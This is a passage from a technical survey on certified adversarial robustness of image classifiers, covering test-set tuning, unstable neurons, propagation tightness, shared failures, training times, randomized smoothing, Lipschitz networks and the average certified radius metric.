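Researchers normally choose hyperparameters on a validation set, which they keep separate from the training and test images, but in certified training they mostly use the test images. De Palma and colleagues say they did this to compare fairly with earlier results obtained the same way. Their reasoning shows why the practice persists, since a team that tuned on separate images would have to compare its results with scores inflated by tuning on the test set.

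Tuning on test images selects both for lucky seeds and for networks that happen to do well on those particular images. A lucky seed can produce a network that really is more robust, as the high correlations on MNIST show, and anyone who uses that network keeps the benefit, whereas a gain that comes from the particular images disappears when the images change.

Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with a random fifth of the training images as the validation set. They verified the selected networks with the full limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set for all four methods at 2/255, and almost always did so at 8/255. They conclude that previous evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise.

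Tuning on the test set was almost certain to give the better front on the test images, because selecting by test score always gives the best front there from any given set of trained networks. The validation-tuned front could have come out ahead only by chance, since the searches were separate. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction. Kaulen and colleagues show the gap in plots and call it substantial, but they don't give a number.

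Some of the gap probably comes from the smaller training set. Holding out a fifth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 40,000, and Kaulen and colleagues do not mention retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000. Certified training seems to benefit from more data. Mao and colleagues saw strong overfitting with published hyperparameters, and Le and Cao list a 3.95-point gain from a 2024 paper on training with generated images.

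By a rough calculation, the two effects could be similar in size. If doubling the training set would cut certified error from 36% to 34%, and error follows a power law in the number of images, then removing a fifth of the images would raise error by about 0.7 points. The paired standard error of 0.39 points at 2/255 implies that each network's own chance variation on the test images has a standard deviation of about $0.39/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$ points. Selecting the best of 20 equally good networks would therefore lower the reported error by about 0.5 points. Nobody has measured the 0.7-point increase, and the 0.5-point reduction depends on how many configurations had a real chance of being selected.

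Two further experiments would separate the effect of selecting on the test set from the effect of training set size. The first would take the configurations chosen on the validation set, retrain them on all 50,000 images, and test them. The second would train on 40,000 images but select configurations by test score. The gap between the resulting front and the validation-tuned one would come from selection alone, because both would use the same amount of training data.

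De Palma and colleagues also used separate validation images in their experiment on approximating the worst-case loss. They trained on the first 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared five values of the trade-off parameter at each radius for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. The selected values gave similar trade-offs for all three methods, which they describe as state of the art for ReLU networks.

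This doesn't contradict the 2026 result, because tuning one parameter over five values leaves much less room to overfit than searching a dozen or more settings over 300 trials. The study also varied only that parameter, so it does not undo any earlier tuning of the others on test images. Its worst-case estimates use only 100 images, but all the candidates shared them, which makes the comparison more precise than is usual for so few images.

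## Measurements other than certified accuracy

Two networks with the same certified accuracy can differ in how well they resist attacks, which images they fail on and how long they take to train and verify. Three common measurements, the share of unstable neurons, model utilisation and propagation tightness, describe only the network itself. Others measure things that affect users, which are resistance to attacks, which images have certificates, accuracy on corrupted images, and running time. Hypervolume and the average certified radius (the mean, over the test images, of the largest radius that a verifier can prove) only summarise certificates in other ways.

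### Unstable neurons

Branch and bound has to split the unstable neurons, so their share indicates how hard a network is to verify. Each of them can also put a kink in the loss surface, which makes it harder for a gradient-based attack to find the worst point in the ball. Computing the exact share is NP-complete, so Mao and colleagues bracket it. For the lower bound, they draw 50 random perturbations from a normal distribution, clip each value to between −1 and 1, multiply by the radius, and count the neurons that switch between active and inactive. For the upper bound, they count the neurons whose interval under IBP contains zero. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

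| Training method | Sampled lower bound (%) | IBP upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 |

CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs, of which 3,500 to 7,900 are unstable per image in the MTL-IBP network and 2,200 to 2,900 in the IBP network.

Mao and colleagues call the sampling extremely effective because its results are very close to the upper bounds for certifiably trained networks, which is fair for IBP but not for MTL-IBP, where the upper bound is more than twice the lower one. Sampling can miss neurons that could switch because random noise rarely pushes all of a neuron's inputs in the same direction. Suppose a neuron adds up 27 pixel values, each of which can change by $\epsilon$. The worst case shifts the sum by $27\epsilon$, but the largest of 50 random shifts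 is typically about $8\epsilon$. The sample would almost certainly miss a neuron that needs a shift of $15\epsilon$ to switch.

On MNIST, ordinary training leaves the most unstable neurons, adversarial training leaves far fewer, and certified training leaves fewer still at the radius used in training. At radius 0.1, IBP has about a third as many as EDAC. Ranking the six certified methods from fewest to most unstable neurons puts IBP first and MTL-IBP last, nearly the reverse of their ranking by certified accuracy at 2/255. Having more unstable neurons isn't an advantage in itself, since adversarially trained networks have more than any of the six and can be certified on hardly any inputs.

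### Model utilisation

Model utilisation is the share of neurons that the unperturbed input activates. Mao and colleagues compute it by running the test images through the network, without any verifier. After ordinary training it is 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. Model utilisation differs from the share of always-inactive neurons discussed earlier, which counts only neurons that stay inactive over the whole perturbation ball.

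Neuron utilisation can't rank methods because neither a high nor a low value is consistently better, although earlier work treated inactive neurons as wasted capacity. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP activate fewer neurons than IBP but have higher natural and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, they activate more neurons than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep neurons active when necessary could be crucial. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods does this at the larger radius.

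### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness, introduced above to explain the effects of width and depth, compares the smallest box around a network's reachable outputs with the box that IBP computes. For ReLU networks, the smallest box is too hard to compute, so *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* uses a local version. Close to a given image, each ReLU is either active or inactive, and the network is linear. For each output, tightness is then the ratio

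$$\tau = \frac{\big|W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1}\cdots D_1 W_1\big|\,\mathbf{1}}{|W_L|\, D_{L-1}\, |W_{L-1}|\cdots D_1\, |W_1|\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where $W_k$ are the weight matrices, $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so opposite signs can cancel. The denominator allows no cancellation.

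In the earlier example, where two hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ and the output adds them, the tightness $\tau$ is 0.5 if both neurons are active. If the second neuron is inactive, the output is $x_1+x_2$, the numerator and denominator are both 2, and $\tau = 1$. Deactivating neurons can make interval bounds exact, which helps explain why IBP training deactivates them.

The local value is only an approximation for a ball of realistic size, because some neurons switch within the ball. A comparison with exact values on a three-layer MNIST network found errors of at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05, rising to 2.2% at 0.1.

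Requiring perfect tightness greatly restricts a network's weights. In a two-layer linear network with no zero weights, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall weight matrix can then be chosen freely. The paper's CIFAR-10 results for a four-layer network show how the drawbacks of tightness depend on the radius. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier papers.

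| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 (%) | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, the two tightest networks have the lowest certified accuracy, and at 8/255 they have the highest. Mao and colleagues extended the comparison to the CTBench networks. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii, tightness and certified accuracy were only weakly related, and networks of similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy. Low tightness alone does not give high certified accuracy, since PGD training has the lowest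 tightness of all but not the best certified accuracy.

These measurements can still help with tuning, because complete verification of every configuration takes too long. When choosing the IBP weight $\alpha$ for AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues looked at the share of unstable neurons and the share of images that interval bounds alone could certify, along with the three accuracies. These show whether the loss puts too much or too little weight on IBP.

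### The gap between attacks and proofs

Adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy is the share of images that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to certify. In CTBench, this gap is largest for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (67.69% adversarial against 64.41% certified). In the other four settings, no certified method has a gap above 0.78 percentage points.

Each of the 328 images in MTL-IBP's gap is there either because the attacks missed a misclassified point or because the network is robust but the verifier ran out of time.

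Weak proofs are probably the main cause of the gap. The gap grows with the share of unstable neurons, from 0.11 points for IBP to 3.28 for MTL-IBP, and verifiers have to split those neurons. Attacks should also work relatively well on these networks, because their loss surfaces have few kinks. Mao and colleagues note that single-step attacks do about as well as stronger ones in certified training. The longer time limits that Kaulen and colleagues tried raised certified accuracy, so weak proofs account for at least some of the gap in their networks. But unstable neurons also make counterexamples harder to find, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause. Running the verifier for much longer on the 328 images would show how many end in a proof and how many in a counterexample.

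Ranking the six methods by adversarial instead of certified accuracy gives the same order on MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet. The order changes at the two large radii. For example, CROWN-IBP falls from joint second to last on MNIST at 0.3, and SABR overtakes MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though most of these differences are only a few tenths of a point. If the comparison includes adversarially trained networks, one of them has the highest adversarial accuracy in every setting, but almost none of its predictions are certified.

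The ranking reverses more clearly in the re-run of CC-Dist by Melis and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist trails AD-CERT by 5.40 points in certified accuracy but resists attack on more images (69.97% against 68.38%). The same happens on TinyImageNet. Either network could be more robust, but AD-CERT is the better choice for a user who needs proofs.

AD-CERT also shows how much adversarial and natural accuracy a network loses when it is trained for certified robustness. Its adversarially trained teacher has the same architecture as the student but a certified accuracy of about zero. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student has 65.08% certified accuracy, but its adversarial accuracy is 4.02 points lower than the teacher's and its natural accuracy is 9.46 points lower. At 8/255, the gaps are 5.30 and 19.86 points. De Palma likewise says that the best certifiably robust networks still have a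 worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than those trained only against attacks.

### Failures that the networks share

Certified accuracy does not record which images a network certifies. The paired comparison above is based on counts of how many of the six CTBench networks certify each image, and these counts also show how far the networks' failures overlap. Mao and colleagues compared them with the counts expected if the networks failed independently. On MNIST at 0.3, the six networks certify 93.81% of images on average, so independent failures would leave $0.0619^6 \times 10{,}000$ images, far less than one, that no network certifies.

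| Setting | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected | Certified by some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 | 164 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 | 368 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 | 3,339 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 | 2,526 |

More overlap than independence predicts is unsurprising, but the size of the overlap on MNIST at 0.3 is still striking, and ordinary misclassification explains only part of it. The most accurate of the six networks misclassifies 126 unperturbed digits, so it correctly classifies at least 326 of the 452 images that no network certifies. The role of misclassification is less clear on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because even the most accurate network misclassifies 4,572 images.

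The overlap also extends to a different architecture. On MNIST at 0.3, the IBP-trained CNN7 leaves 620 images uncertified, and the smaller CNN5 fails to certify 526 of them, compared with the 48 expected if failures were independent. Mao and colleagues infer that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and they propose training on easier images first.

The overlap makes the effective test set small, because only images that some networks certify and others don't can affect the ranking of methods. On MNIST at 0.3, all six networks certify 9,180 images and all fail on 452, so the other 368 determine every difference between them. TAPS certifies 215 of these and IBP 200, which gives totals of 93.95% and 93.80%.

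Two methods with the same total may also certify different images. CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP both certify 9,390 images here, but the totals don't show whether these are the same images. If they differ, a user whose inputs resemble the images that only one network certifies could be better off with that network.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

A certificate covers every change within the radius, even ones no camera would produce, but not larger everyday changes such as heavy blur. Mao and colleagues therefore tested their networks on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST test set with 15 kinds of corruption, and on the similar CIFAR-10-C. None of the networks was trained on these corruptions. They report accuracy on the corrupted images divided by natural accuracy.

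Certified training improved this ratio over ordinary training for many corruptions, including blur, noise and pixelation, but worsened it for global changes in brightness and contrast. Both effects were large. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. Mao and colleagues explain that blur and noise leave the image near the original, where robust training helps, while global changes move it further away. Brightening every pixel by 0.3 stays within a ball of radius 0.3, so it cannot fool a network on an image certified at that radius. A large loss of accuracy from brightness must therefore come from stronger shifts.

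The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on corrupted images, and the training radius rarely made much difference. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide for users who expect images degraded by bad weather or a dirty lens.

The ratio can also mislead when networks differ in natural accuracy. On MNIST this hardly matters, because all the networks have nearly the same natural accuracy. Suppose that on CIFAR-10 the IBP network trained for 8/255 keeps 95% of its natural accuracy on blurred images, while an ordinarily trained network keeps 70%. The IBP network would have the higher ratio, but it would classify 46% of the blurred images correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary network. A user would want the ordinary network unless certificates mattered more.

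### Training and certification time

Mao and colleagues also report how long each method took to train and how long its network took to certify. Each cell gives the two times in that order, in thousands of seconds.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 32 | 12 / 130 | 11 / 19 | 67 / 4.9 |
| CROWN-IBP | 5.6 / 1.8 | 5.4 / 26 | 27 / 190 | 21 / 20 | 200 / 13 |
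| SABR | 18 / 6.0 | 9.7 / 52 | 24 / 160 | 41 / 65 | 110 / 18 |
| TAPS | 38 / 6.0 | 7.1 / 47 | 110 / 110 | 33 / 40 | 280 / 15 |
| STAPS | 25 / 6.9 | 14 / 51 | 45 / 300 | 99 / 42 | 330 / 26 |
| MTL-IBP | 6.8 / 6.8 | 5.5 / 44 | 36 / 270 | 22 / 56 | 150 / 5.1 |

Times can be compared within a column but not always between columns, because the CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255 and the TinyImageNet runs used a different graphics card from the others.

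Counting passes through the network gives a poor estimate of these times. Mao and colleagues estimate that an IBP update takes as much computation as two ordinary training steps and a SABR update as much as $M+2$, where $M$ is the total number of attack steps. With eight steps and three restarts, $M$ is 24, so SABR should take 13 times as long as IBP at 2/255, but the measured ratio is only 2.

At 8/255, certification time mostly depends on how many images the verifier leaves undecided. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the 77 undecided images for SABR's network would take 77,000 seconds, and the measured total is 65,000. The same calculation for IBP gives 20,000 seconds, and the measured total is 19,000. The 5,100 seconds for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet look too low by this estimate, because 76 images remained undecided. The estimate fails for IBP at 2/255, where the verifier spent 130,000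 seconds but left only 11 images undecided.

Considering training time narrows the choice of methods. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP, TAPS and STAPS each took longer to train than some other method with higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, for example, STAPS took nine times as long to train as IBP and certified 17 fewer images. The case for TAPS is stronger on MNIST, where it has the highest certified accuracy at both radii, although its lead at 0.3 is only five images.

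Published estimates of a distillation method's compute can leave out training the teacher. Melis and colleagues, for example, estimate that AD-CERT adds only one pass through the teacher to each MTL-IBP update. Their teacher for radius 2/255 is an existing CTBench network that took 28,000 seconds to train, nearly as long as MTL-IBP. Anyone using AD-CERT on a new dataset would have to train a teacher first. At this radius, AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.67 points.

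Whether a slower method is worth the extra time depends on the radius and on how many times someone has to train it. At 2/255, replacing IBP with MTL-IBP adds about 46 hours of training and certification, and gains 8.42 points of certified and 11.33 points of natural accuracy. Most users would accept that, since they spend the time once and benefit on every later input. At 8/255, the same change adds 13 hours and gains 0.13 points of certified accuracy, which is within the variation between seeds, so the only real reason to make it is the 5.77-point gain in natural accuracy. A researcher who tries 250 configurations needs about 69 more days of training on one card at 2/255, and 32 more days at 8/255.

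## Comparisons across norms and kinds of guarantee

The three main ways to obtain a network with certificates are IBP-based training, bounding the network's Lipschitz constant, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and counts the votes. De Palma notes that the last two work best in the Euclidean norm, whereas IBP-based methods target the maximum norm. Smoothing also differs in its guarantee, which holds only with high probability. Scores from the three families are therefore easy to misread when they appear side by side.

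### One forward pass or 100,000

Brau and colleagues also give the margin formula quoted earlier for other norms. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{2^{1/q}\,L}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The certified radius is the margin between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt2\,L$ in the Euclidean norm, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. In the maximum norm the divisor is $2L$, because two scores can each change by $L$ times the perturbation size in opposite directions. One forward pass gives the margin, so there is no timeout to set or verifier to choose. The hard part is keeping $L$ small. Some methods add a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which keeps each layer's constant close to 1 but not exactly 1. Others compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that guarantees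 a constant of at most 1 for each layer, or use an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal.

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and predicts the class that the base classifier outputs most often. If that class has probability $p_A$, the prediction cannot change within the Euclidean radius

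$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

Researchers can't compute $p_A$ exactly, so they classify $N$ noisy copies of the input, usually 100,000, and take a lower bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$, usually 99.9%. Even if all $N$ copies get the same class, this bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$, because a class with probability $p$ wins all $N$ votes with probability $p^N$. For the usual values the bound is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, however robust the classifier is.

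The radius also depends on which formula the evaluator uses. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares the one above with a version that includes the runner-up's probability $p_B$:

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The two formulas agree when $p_B = 1-p_A$. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the simpler formula certifies nothing when $p_A$ is at most one half, while the other can still give a positive radius, such as 0.36 for $\sigma = 1$, $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.2$. The same network can therefore have a higher certified accuracy under one formula than under the other, much as it can under two verifiers.

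### What 99.9% means

At $\alpha = 0.001$, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most ten, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. That is less than the variation between seeds on CIFAR-10, so the chance of wrong certificates hardly affects a benchmark score.

The compute needed at deployment matters more. A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so whoever relies on it has to run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. An IBP-trained network runs at ordinary speed once someone has verified it, and a Lipschitz network computes its prediction and certificate together. Two methods with equal certified accuracy can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude in running time, which a table of accuracies doesn't show.

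### The SoK benchmark

In their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Li, Xie and Li (2020) ran deterministic verifiers and smoothing in a common toolbox, but kept them separate because their certificates mean different things and apply to different kinds of model.

For the deterministic group, they trained seven CIFAR-10 networks of 50 to about 200,000 neurons, each once against PGD attacks and once with CROWN-IBP. They then ran each verifier on the same 100 test images at 8/255, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. These are the certified accuracies, in percent, on the smallest and largest networks:

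| Verifier | Smallest, PGD | Smallest, CROWN-IBP | Largest, PGD | Largest, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 19 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch and bound | 19 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | 15 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 9 | 27 | 0 | 25 |
| IBP | 0 | 27 | 0 | 28 |
| Adversarial accuracy (upper limit) | 22 | 28 | 41 | 31 |

On the smallest network, the exact solver did best, though every verifier in the table did equally well after CROWN-IBP training. On the largest, only the two bounds that need the least computation certified a useful share of images. The exact solver scored zero there because of the 60-second limit, since it can't be looser than IBP if it has time to finish. Li and colleagues conclude that a robustly trained model needs the verifier that matches its training. With 100 images, a score of 28% has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 3-point gap between IBP and CROWN-IBP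 on the largest network could be due to chance.

The smoothing experiments used 500 test images and 100,000 noisy copies of each. With the same architecture and training, three ways of proving the radius gave 34.2%, 62.2% and 68.8% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. Varying the training instead, on another architecture, gave 61.2% with plain noise, 73.0% with adversarial training and 81.8% with adversarial training plus pretraining. The proof and the training both matter a great deal, so if a paper changes both at once, readers can't tell which one helped.

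### How far the SoK scores have been passed

Mao and colleagues call the SoK benchmark outdated because its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Later methods have reached 94.00% and 65.08% in these settings.

However, those two figures understate the results known at the time. The SoK paper also has a leaderboard of results published up to August 2022, with much higher scores. Mao and colleagues probably took their figures from the networks that Li and colleagues ran themselves. Progress looks quite different when measured against the leaderboard. All figures are certified accuracies in percent.

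| Setting | Leaderboard, best deterministic | Leaderboard, best smoothing | Best later IBP-based result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3 | 93.20 (Lipschitz) | – | 94.00 (IBP, Kaulen and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 65.08 (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 40.06 (Lipschitz) | – | 35.74 (MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues) |

At 8/255, a Lipschitz network from 2022 or earlier is more than four points ahead of every IBP-based network discussed above. It belongs to a family whose neurons compute

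$$\lVert x-w\rVert_\infty + b$$

instead of a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. If no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the largest difference between $x$ and $w$ can't change by more than $\epsilon$ either, so each neuron has constant 1 in the maximum norm and the whole network can be certified from its margin. The contest between IBP and its successors in this setting, where CTBench found a lead of 13 images, is therefore a contest for the best ReLU network. De Palma limits the claims for CC-Dist to ReLU networks, but Mao and colleagues describe CTBench's results as a new state of the art without that limit. The design is not better everywhere, since it reached only 54.12% at 2/255.

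The leaderboard understates smoothing's lead over Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (0.141). At that radius, it lists smoothing first with 65.6% and a Lipschitz network second with 59.16%. But it also lists a smoothing result of 81% at the larger radius of 0.25. Any network that certifies 81% of images at 0.25 certifies at least 81% at 0.141, so smoothing actually led by about 22 points at 36/255, not 6. This mistake is easy to make because papers on Lipschitz networks and papers on smoothing report different radii.

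### Ranking Lipschitz networks

Brau and colleagues decline to rank the ways of building these networks, because the best choice depends on memory, computing time, architecture and the target radius. They refer readers to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, a 2024 paper by Prach, Brau and two co-workers, which compares the layers on memory use, speed and certified accuracy. It found that layers with a residual term, which add their input back to their output, perform better. Measuring time and memory is essential for this family because the layers compute their weights in quite different ways. Some let the user store the finished weights after training, but SOC does not, because it approximates its convolution by a series that it has to evaluate again for every image.

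Comparisons also depend on the training loss, which usually subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, often $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$ for the target radius $\epsilon$, and divides the scores by a temperature. Higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower natural accuracy, so a layer can compare favourably at a radius of 36/255 but not at 108/255.

Extra training data can outweigh both. Many recent papers on Lipschitz networks add images from a generative model to the training set, and Brau and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points of certified accuracy. They also cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points. By comparison, the two best Lipschitz networks on the SoK leaderboard at 36/255 were 0.76 points apart. A new layer trained on generated images could easily beat a better, older layer trained without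 them. The same problem affects comparisons with CTBench, whose networks are trained only on the standard training set.

Even a one-pass certificate can be wrong if the constant $L$ is wrong. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose and approaches the true value from below. For a layer that doubles one input and leaves the other unchanged, $L = 2$. Starting from equal components, the method estimates 1.58, then 1.96. Stopping at the first value would inflate every certified radius by 26%. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and co-workers that found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a training method for networks with one-pass certificates. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded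 on more images than the code had left uncertified. The best deterministic score at this radius on the SoK leaderboard is 69.79%, so 98.42% should have looked suspicious even without the attacks.

### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often rank methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. Since an image with radius $R$ is certified at every radius up to $R$, ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Like hypervolume, it reduces a curve to one number, so quite different curves can have the same ACR.

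A few very large radii can outweigh many certified images. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the test set has 100 images.

- Network A classifies seven images correctly under practically all noise, so each has the maximum radius of 3.8. It gets the other 93 wrong. Its ACR is $7 \times 3.8/100 = 0.27$.
- Network B classifies every image correctly on 60% of the noisy copies, which gives each a radius of about 0.25. Its ACR is 0.25.

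A ranks higher, although at a radius of 0.2 it certifies seven images and B certifies all 100.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give a more formal version of this objection. They prove that a classifier that always outputs the same class can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies. They also show that the ranking can depend on $N$. On a balanced two-class dataset with $\sigma = 1$, they compare such a constant classifier with one that has $p_A = 0.9$ on every image:

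| Noisy copies $N$ | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, $p_A = 0.9$ everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always wins. At the usual 100,000 it reaches 1.9, and the other can't exceed 1.28.

The theorem is less of a concern for the datasets that researchers use. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier is right on a tenth of the images, so its ACR at $\sigma = 1$ and the usual $N$ is 0.38, below the 0.534 of the simplest smoothing method. Raising its ACR to 1 would take about $10^{24}$ noisy copies per image.

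The bias towards easy images is the more practical problem. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues tested whether a method could exploit this. They modified Gaussian training, which trains on noisy images, by discarding images with low $p_A$ after a warm-up, sampling easy images more often, and replacing random noise with noise chosen to fool the classifier. This gave the highest ACR of any method they compared on CIFAR-10, at all three noise levels. The table shows some of the results at $\sigma = 0.5$, with certified accuracy in percent at several Euclidean radii. CAT-RS was the best earlier method by ACR.

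| Method | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

Average certified radius (ACR) is a third higher for CAT-RS than for Gaussian training, but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is lower. ACR alone does not show that their certified accuracy curves cross. Of the ten papers in Sun and colleagues' survey that customised the model and claimed the state of the art, seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

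Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels or the distribution of $p_A$ for a large $N$. In their own results, if each method may use its best $\sigma$ for each radius, their method leads at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5, and CAT-RS beats Gaussian training at all of them. At radius 0.5, their method reaches 59.3%, CAT-RS 58.8% and Gaussian training 50.0%. Gaussian training leads only in natural accuracy (81.3% against 76.6%). The methods that looked better by ACR are therefore mostly better for a user who fixes a radius first, and Sun and colleagues concede that the field has made real progress at large radii. The distribution of $p_A$ is the stricter test, since one network clearly beats another only if it has the larger share of images above every threshold from 0.5 to 1.

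### Smoothing against IBP on CIFAR-10

CTBench includes a short comparison with adaptive randomized smoothing (ARS), a 2024 method by Lyu and co-workers. Mao and colleagues describe ARS as the state of the art in smoothing for the maximum norm. The smoothing rows appear to be quoted. Each CTBench row combines two networks, one for each radius.

| Method | Natural (%) | Certified at 2/255 (%) | Certified at 8/255 (%) |
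|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 48.51 | 55.99 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 54.28 | 64.41 | 35.41 |
| ARS, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 73.61 | 48.79 | 0.00 |
| ARS, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 65.47 | 51.98 | 8.96 |
| ARS, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 39.86 | 31.41 | 14.57 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that smoothing certifies fewer images, which agrees with the wider literature, where deterministic methods do best under the maximum norm. The gap at 8/255 arises because Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball, and covering a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the largest possible radius is 0.95, so certified accuracy at 8/255 must be zero. With $\sigma = 0.5$ an image needs at least 99.97% of the votes to be certified. More noise relaxes this requirement but lowers natural accuracy.

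This handicap doesn't make the comparison unfair, because a user who needs maximum-norm certificates is worse off with a Euclidean one, whatever the method was designed for. But it does mean that we can't draw a general conclusion about smoothing from the table.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. In the SoK benchmark, Li and colleagues certified 65.0% at 2/255 and 25.4% at 8/255 by smoothing an adversarially trained network, and their leaderboard lists 68.2% at 2/255. Both 2/255 scores are above MTL-IBP's 64.41%, although the 65.0% comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is best treated as a tie. These results were available years before CTBench. The conclusion that deterministic methods dominate holds at 8/255, where they lead by ten points or more, but not at 2/255.

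The ARS rows may also contain an error, since CTBench reports the same 48.79% for $\sigma = 0.12$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. The table compares methods that Mao and colleagues tuned themselves with scores taken from another paper, the practice that CTBench was meant to replace. They do call the study preliminary, and suggest that smoothing needs its own common library because smoothing papers differ in architecture, training and noise.

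Mao and colleagues' other reason for restricting CTBench to the maximum norm is weaker. They argue that no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms. This is true of bound propagation, because a Euclidean ball loses its shape after a linear layer and a ReLU, and a box enclosing a ball of radius 1 would contain every possible image. But Lipschitz networks are deterministic, work in the Euclidean norm and had reached 59.16% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by 2022. One of them, LipNeXt (2026), has scaled to billions of parameters.
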